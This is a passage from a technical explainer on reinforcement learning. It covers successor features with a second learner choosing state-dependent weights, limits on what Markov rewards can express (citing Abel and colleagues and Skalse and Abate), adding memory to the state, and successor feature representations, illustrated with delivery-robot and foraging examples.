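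In the delivery robot example with the junction, the two specialised base policies kept GPI from choosing route C at equal weights, because each policy predicted only 0.8 of one feature there. A second learner can correct this by outputting z = (−0.71, −0.71) at the depot. Routes A and B then score −0.71 and route C scores −0.57, so the robot takes C. At the junction, the learner outputs (0.71, 0.71), and the robot takes the middle branch and collects 0.6 of each feature. This is the best possible result at equal weights, and it requires no new base policy.

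Alegre and colleagues build the set of base policies as follows:

1. Train one base policy, for example at equal weights.
2. Train the second learner to do as well as it can with the stored policies, concentrating on corner weights, where the best available policy changes.
3. At each corner weight, check whether some action in some state would do better than the one the second learner chooses.
4. If there is no such action at any corner weight, stop. Otherwise, train a new base policy for one of the weights that failed, discard any policies that have become redundant and return to step 2.

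The check in step 3 uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more return the agent gets by taking that action once and then following the second learner than by following the second learner throughout. If the second learner has finished training and an action still has a positive advantage, no choice of z makes GPI take that action, so the stored policies are insufficient. In practice, the researchers estimate advantages from recorded experience and train the next policy at the weights where the average positive advantage is largest. Their proof that the final set handles every w assumes that each training run finds an optimal solution, which is only approximately true with neural networks.

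### Goals beyond any fixed weighting

Alegre and colleagues also prove that the method can solve some tasks that no fixed w describes. It can do so when the right action in every state is one that an optimal policy for some weighting would take, even if the weighting differs from state to state. The second learner can reproduce each of those policies, so it can switch between them by outputting the appropriate z in each state. An agent that keeps one policy from a convex coverage set for the whole run cannot do this.

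They tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with five items of each of two types, where the agent had to collect every item of one type before touching the other. The second type should therefore have no positive weight until the last item of the first type is gone. The agent can see which items remain, so it can tell from the current state when to switch. The method solved the task. Alver and Precup's approach, which uses one base policy per feature and a learner that chooses among fixed weight vectors, also solved it but took longer. A standard deep Q-network, which had to learn every move from scratch, failed.

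State-dependent weights can describe almost any goal. If every state has at least one non-zero feature, a designer can reproduce any reward that depends only on the state by choosing the weights for each state. In the earlier delivery example, the weight on the robot being at the door would be positive when the customer is there and zero otherwise.

But the agent may be unable to act on such weights, because GPI only ever takes the action with the highest weighted score. In a version of Alegre and colleagues' counterexample, an agent makes one choice between four options:

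| Option | Features | Weights in the resulting state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (−1, −1) | −3 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (−1, −1) | −3 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |

Option 4 is the best, but its features are the average of the other three options' features. Its score under any z is therefore the average of their scores, so at least one of them scores higher. GPI never chooses option 4, whatever the second learner outputs, and adding base policies does not help.

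### What the person controls now

The foraging agent's user now sets the desirability ranges instead of the weights, and the second learner finds the weights that earn the most reward under those ranges.

The weights become harder to interpret. At the depot, the delivery robot's second learner outputs negative weights on both parcels and energy because this is the only way to get the robot onto the route that provides both. An operator who read those weights as the robot's priorities would conclude that it was meant to avoid parcels and energy. The pattern is easier to follow in a simulated highway task, where an operator wanted a car to drive fast and stay in the rightmost lane. While that lane was occupied, the second learner mostly used a base policy that accelerated. After ten steps it switched to one that favoured the right lane, and ten steps later it switched back.

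Changing the goal can also require more training. Alegre and colleagues' second learner takes w as an input, so an operator can still change a linear goal immediately. But an operator who changes the foraging agent's desirability ranges has to retrain the second learner, though not the base policies.

Mistakes in the goal also matter more, because the second learner will choose whatever weights exploit them. The foraging agent is meant to keep its nutrients within bounds, but its reward is zero whenever it eats nothing. It therefore loses no reward when a level drifts out of bounds, unless it then eats the wrong food. A designer who cares about the levels themselves would have to reward the agent at every step for keeping them within bounds.

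*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews other agents whose priorities change. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the value of an outcome depends on the state of the agent's body, so the agent can prepare for a shortage. Other methods adapt to new preferences during training, but a person still has to supply them. Meinert and colleagues found no published test of a single agent that revises its own trade-offs between objectives, delays and risks throughout one continuous lifetime.

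### A goal that no reward for the current step can express

The second learner still needs a reward. Designers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, but this kind of reward cannot express every goal.

Suppose the delivery robot makes two stops on each trip and loads a crate of either apples or bread at each stop. A shop wants one crate of each, in either order. The robot's state includes which stop it is at, but not what it has already loaded. Let a₁ and b₁ be the rewards for loading apples and bread at the first stop, and a₂ and b₂ the rewards at the second, with discounting included.

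| First stop | Second stop | Return | Acceptable to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Bread | a₁ + b₂ | Yes |
| Bread | Apples | b₁ + a₂ | Yes |
| Apples | Apples | a₁ + a₂ | No |
| Bread | Bread | b₁ + b₂ | No |

The returns of the two acceptable trips add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of the four rewards can make both acceptable trips score higher than both unacceptable ones. Better features would not help, because this holds for any reward that depends only on the current state and action, linear or not.

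*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an equivalent example, in which an agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. In another example from the paper, an agent on a grid may walk in any direction as long as it never changes direction.

A designer could reward only one acceptable order, giving a reward of 1 for apples at the first stop and 1 for bread at the second. A perfect robot would then load apples followed by bread. But if the first stop runs out of apples, the robot loads bread there and then loads bread again, because only bread earns a reward at the second stop. Bread followed by apples would satisfy the shop, but it gets the lowest score.

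Whether this limit matters depends on what counts as expressing a goal. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. But they require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because agents in complicated environments rarely find the optimal policy, and training then depends on how the reward ranks imperfect ones.

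Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of runs. They prove that each kind includes goals that no Markov reward can express. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known, finite environment or determines that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. A reward that works in one environment may fail in another, and sometimes no single reward works in both.

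According to Skalse and Abate, Michael Bowling and colleagues found general conditions under which a Markov reward can express a person's preferences. The conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility, which describe consistent preferences between gambles, plus one more axiom. Together, these axioms are necessary and sufficient, whether the agent maximises a discounted sum, a long-run average or the total over an episode. Skalse and Abate consider such axioms difficult to apply in practice, so they examine particular kinds of goal instead.

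### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Suppose a designer uses some rule to rank policies by their expected feature totals. Skalse and Abate show that, whatever the rule, if some Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then so does some weighted sum of the features. A designer who wants to maximise the lowest expected total, for example, gains nothing by replacing the weighted sum with a more complicated per-step reward. Except in degenerate cases, goals like this need the methods for nonlinear utilities described in the previous section.

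Risk is another obstacle. Skalse and Abate compare a certain reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or 0. The gamble has a higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person might prefer the certain reward. One way to model caution is to score each run by the square root of its total:

| Reward already collected | Score with the certain 5 | Average score with the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
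| 0 | 2.24 | 1.66 | Certain 5 |
| 100 | 10.25 | 10.27 | Gamble |

The right choice depends on what the agent has already collected. If the agent's state is the same in both rows, a Markov reward can't make the agent choose differently. Skalse and Abate prove that if one Markov reward ranks all conceivable runs in the same order as another, its return must be a constant plus a positive multiple of the other's. This rules out the square root and the other standard formulas for caution. The proof requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all practical systems have.

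Skalse and Abate's third kind of goal, modal goals, concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does, such as a rule that the delivery robot must always be able to return to the depot. In a known building, the designer can list the rooms with no way back and penalise the robot for entering them. If a door later starts to lock behind the robot, the list is no longer correct. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any modal goal, some Markov reward matches it in a given environment, but no single Markov reward matches it in every environment unless the goal didn't depend on what was possible. Krakovna and colleagues try to reward something of this kind with a bonus for keeping future tasks achievable, which requires the agent to work out what remains possible.

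### Adding memory to the state

One way to handle the crate example is to add what the robot has already loaded to its state. The designer can then give a reward of 1 at the second stop for loading whichever crate is missing. The reward is Markov again, and it still works when the first stop runs out of apples. It can also be linear, with "completes the order" as a feature.

The same repair works for caution if the agent remembers its total so far, like Kim and colleagues' agents in the previous section. If the state contained the entire history, a Markov reward could express any ranking of finite runs. Skalse and Abate make a similar point about tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached in only one way and so identifies the past. The designer can then transform the returns however they like. But this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward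 may produce different behaviour in other environments.

The main drawback of adding history to the state is that it multiplies the number of states. Remembering whether the robot has loaded each of ten kinds of goods turns every location into 1,024 states. Remembering the full history adds far more, since an agent with four actions has about 1.1 trillion possible action sequences over 20 steps. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason to study Markov rewards rather than rewards that depend on the full history. Successor features stored before the state is expanded also do not cover the added information.

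A designer can limit the added memory by storing only what affects the goal. The foraging agent stores its two nutrient levels and a flag for whether it has eaten since the second learner last chose weights. But the designer has to know in advance which parts of the past will matter, just as they have to know which features to measure. Memory also does not solve the problem of the locking door, because a record of where the robot has been does not show which routes are still open.

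### Predicting combinations of features

When a goal is nonlinear in the current features, the designer can change what the stored policies predict. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2023), in *Successor Feature Representations*, replace the total of each feature with a prediction of how often each combination of feature values will occur:

ξ^π(s, a, φ) = P(φ₁ = φ) + γP(φ₂ = φ) + γ²P(φ₃ = φ) + …

Here φ is one particular combination, and the probabilities assume that the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. For any reward function R of the current features, the value is

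Q^π(s, a) = sum over all φ of R(φ) × ξ^π(s, a, φ)

The robot in the earlier example should be at a customer's door at the same time as the customer. The table compares two runs, ignoring discounting.

| Run | Feature totals (robot, customer) | Steps with only the robot there | Steps with only the customer there | Steps with both there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits and delivers | (11, 1) | 10 | 0 | 1 |
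| Leaves just before the customer arrives | (11, 1) | 11 | 1 | 0 |

The two runs have identical totals, so no weighting of those totals can favour the successful run. An agent that predicts the last three columns can assign a reward of 1 to the last column and 0 to the other two, which gives the successful run a value of 1 and the other run a value of 0.

The agent can use these values in GPI as before. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda bound the loss using the difference between the new reward function and the nearest one used in training, plus the estimation error. The bound has no extra term for rewards outside the span of the features, because the reward can now be any function of the features.

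They tested the method in a four-room environment with objects of two colours and two shapes. Each agent learned 300 tasks in a row, reusing its earlier policies. In one set of tasks, every combination of colour and shape had its own random reward, so an orange box could be valuable even if other orange objects and other boxes were not. The new method earned more than ordinary successor features and Q-learning. Its advantage over successor features depended on how badly a linear reward fitted the task. When the average error of the best linear fit was 0.125, the two did about equally well. At 1.625, successor features earned less than half as much. The new method also did better on linear tasks, where both can represent the reward exactly. The researchers suggest that a network may learn its predictions more easily. When the agents had to learn their own features, the two methods performed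 similarly.

However, the method requires many more predictions, because it in effect treats every combination as a separate feature of a linear reward. An operator may also have to specify a reward for each combination instead of one weight per feature.

Continuous features have to be divided into bins. In a driving task where the reward depended on the distances to three markers, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda binned each distance separately. Their agent did best when it knew the reward function, while ordinary successor features did worse than Q-learning. Separate bins can represent only rewards that are sums of one function per feature, so they could not represent a reward that requires the robot and the customer to be at the door together.

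The method also uses only the current features, so a designer would have to include the nutrient levels among them to use it for the foraging task. If the features record each level as a whole number from 0 to 19 and which of the three foods the agent has just eaten, if any, there are 20 × 20 × 4 = 1,600 combinations to predict, compared with two nutrient totals for each of the original base policies.
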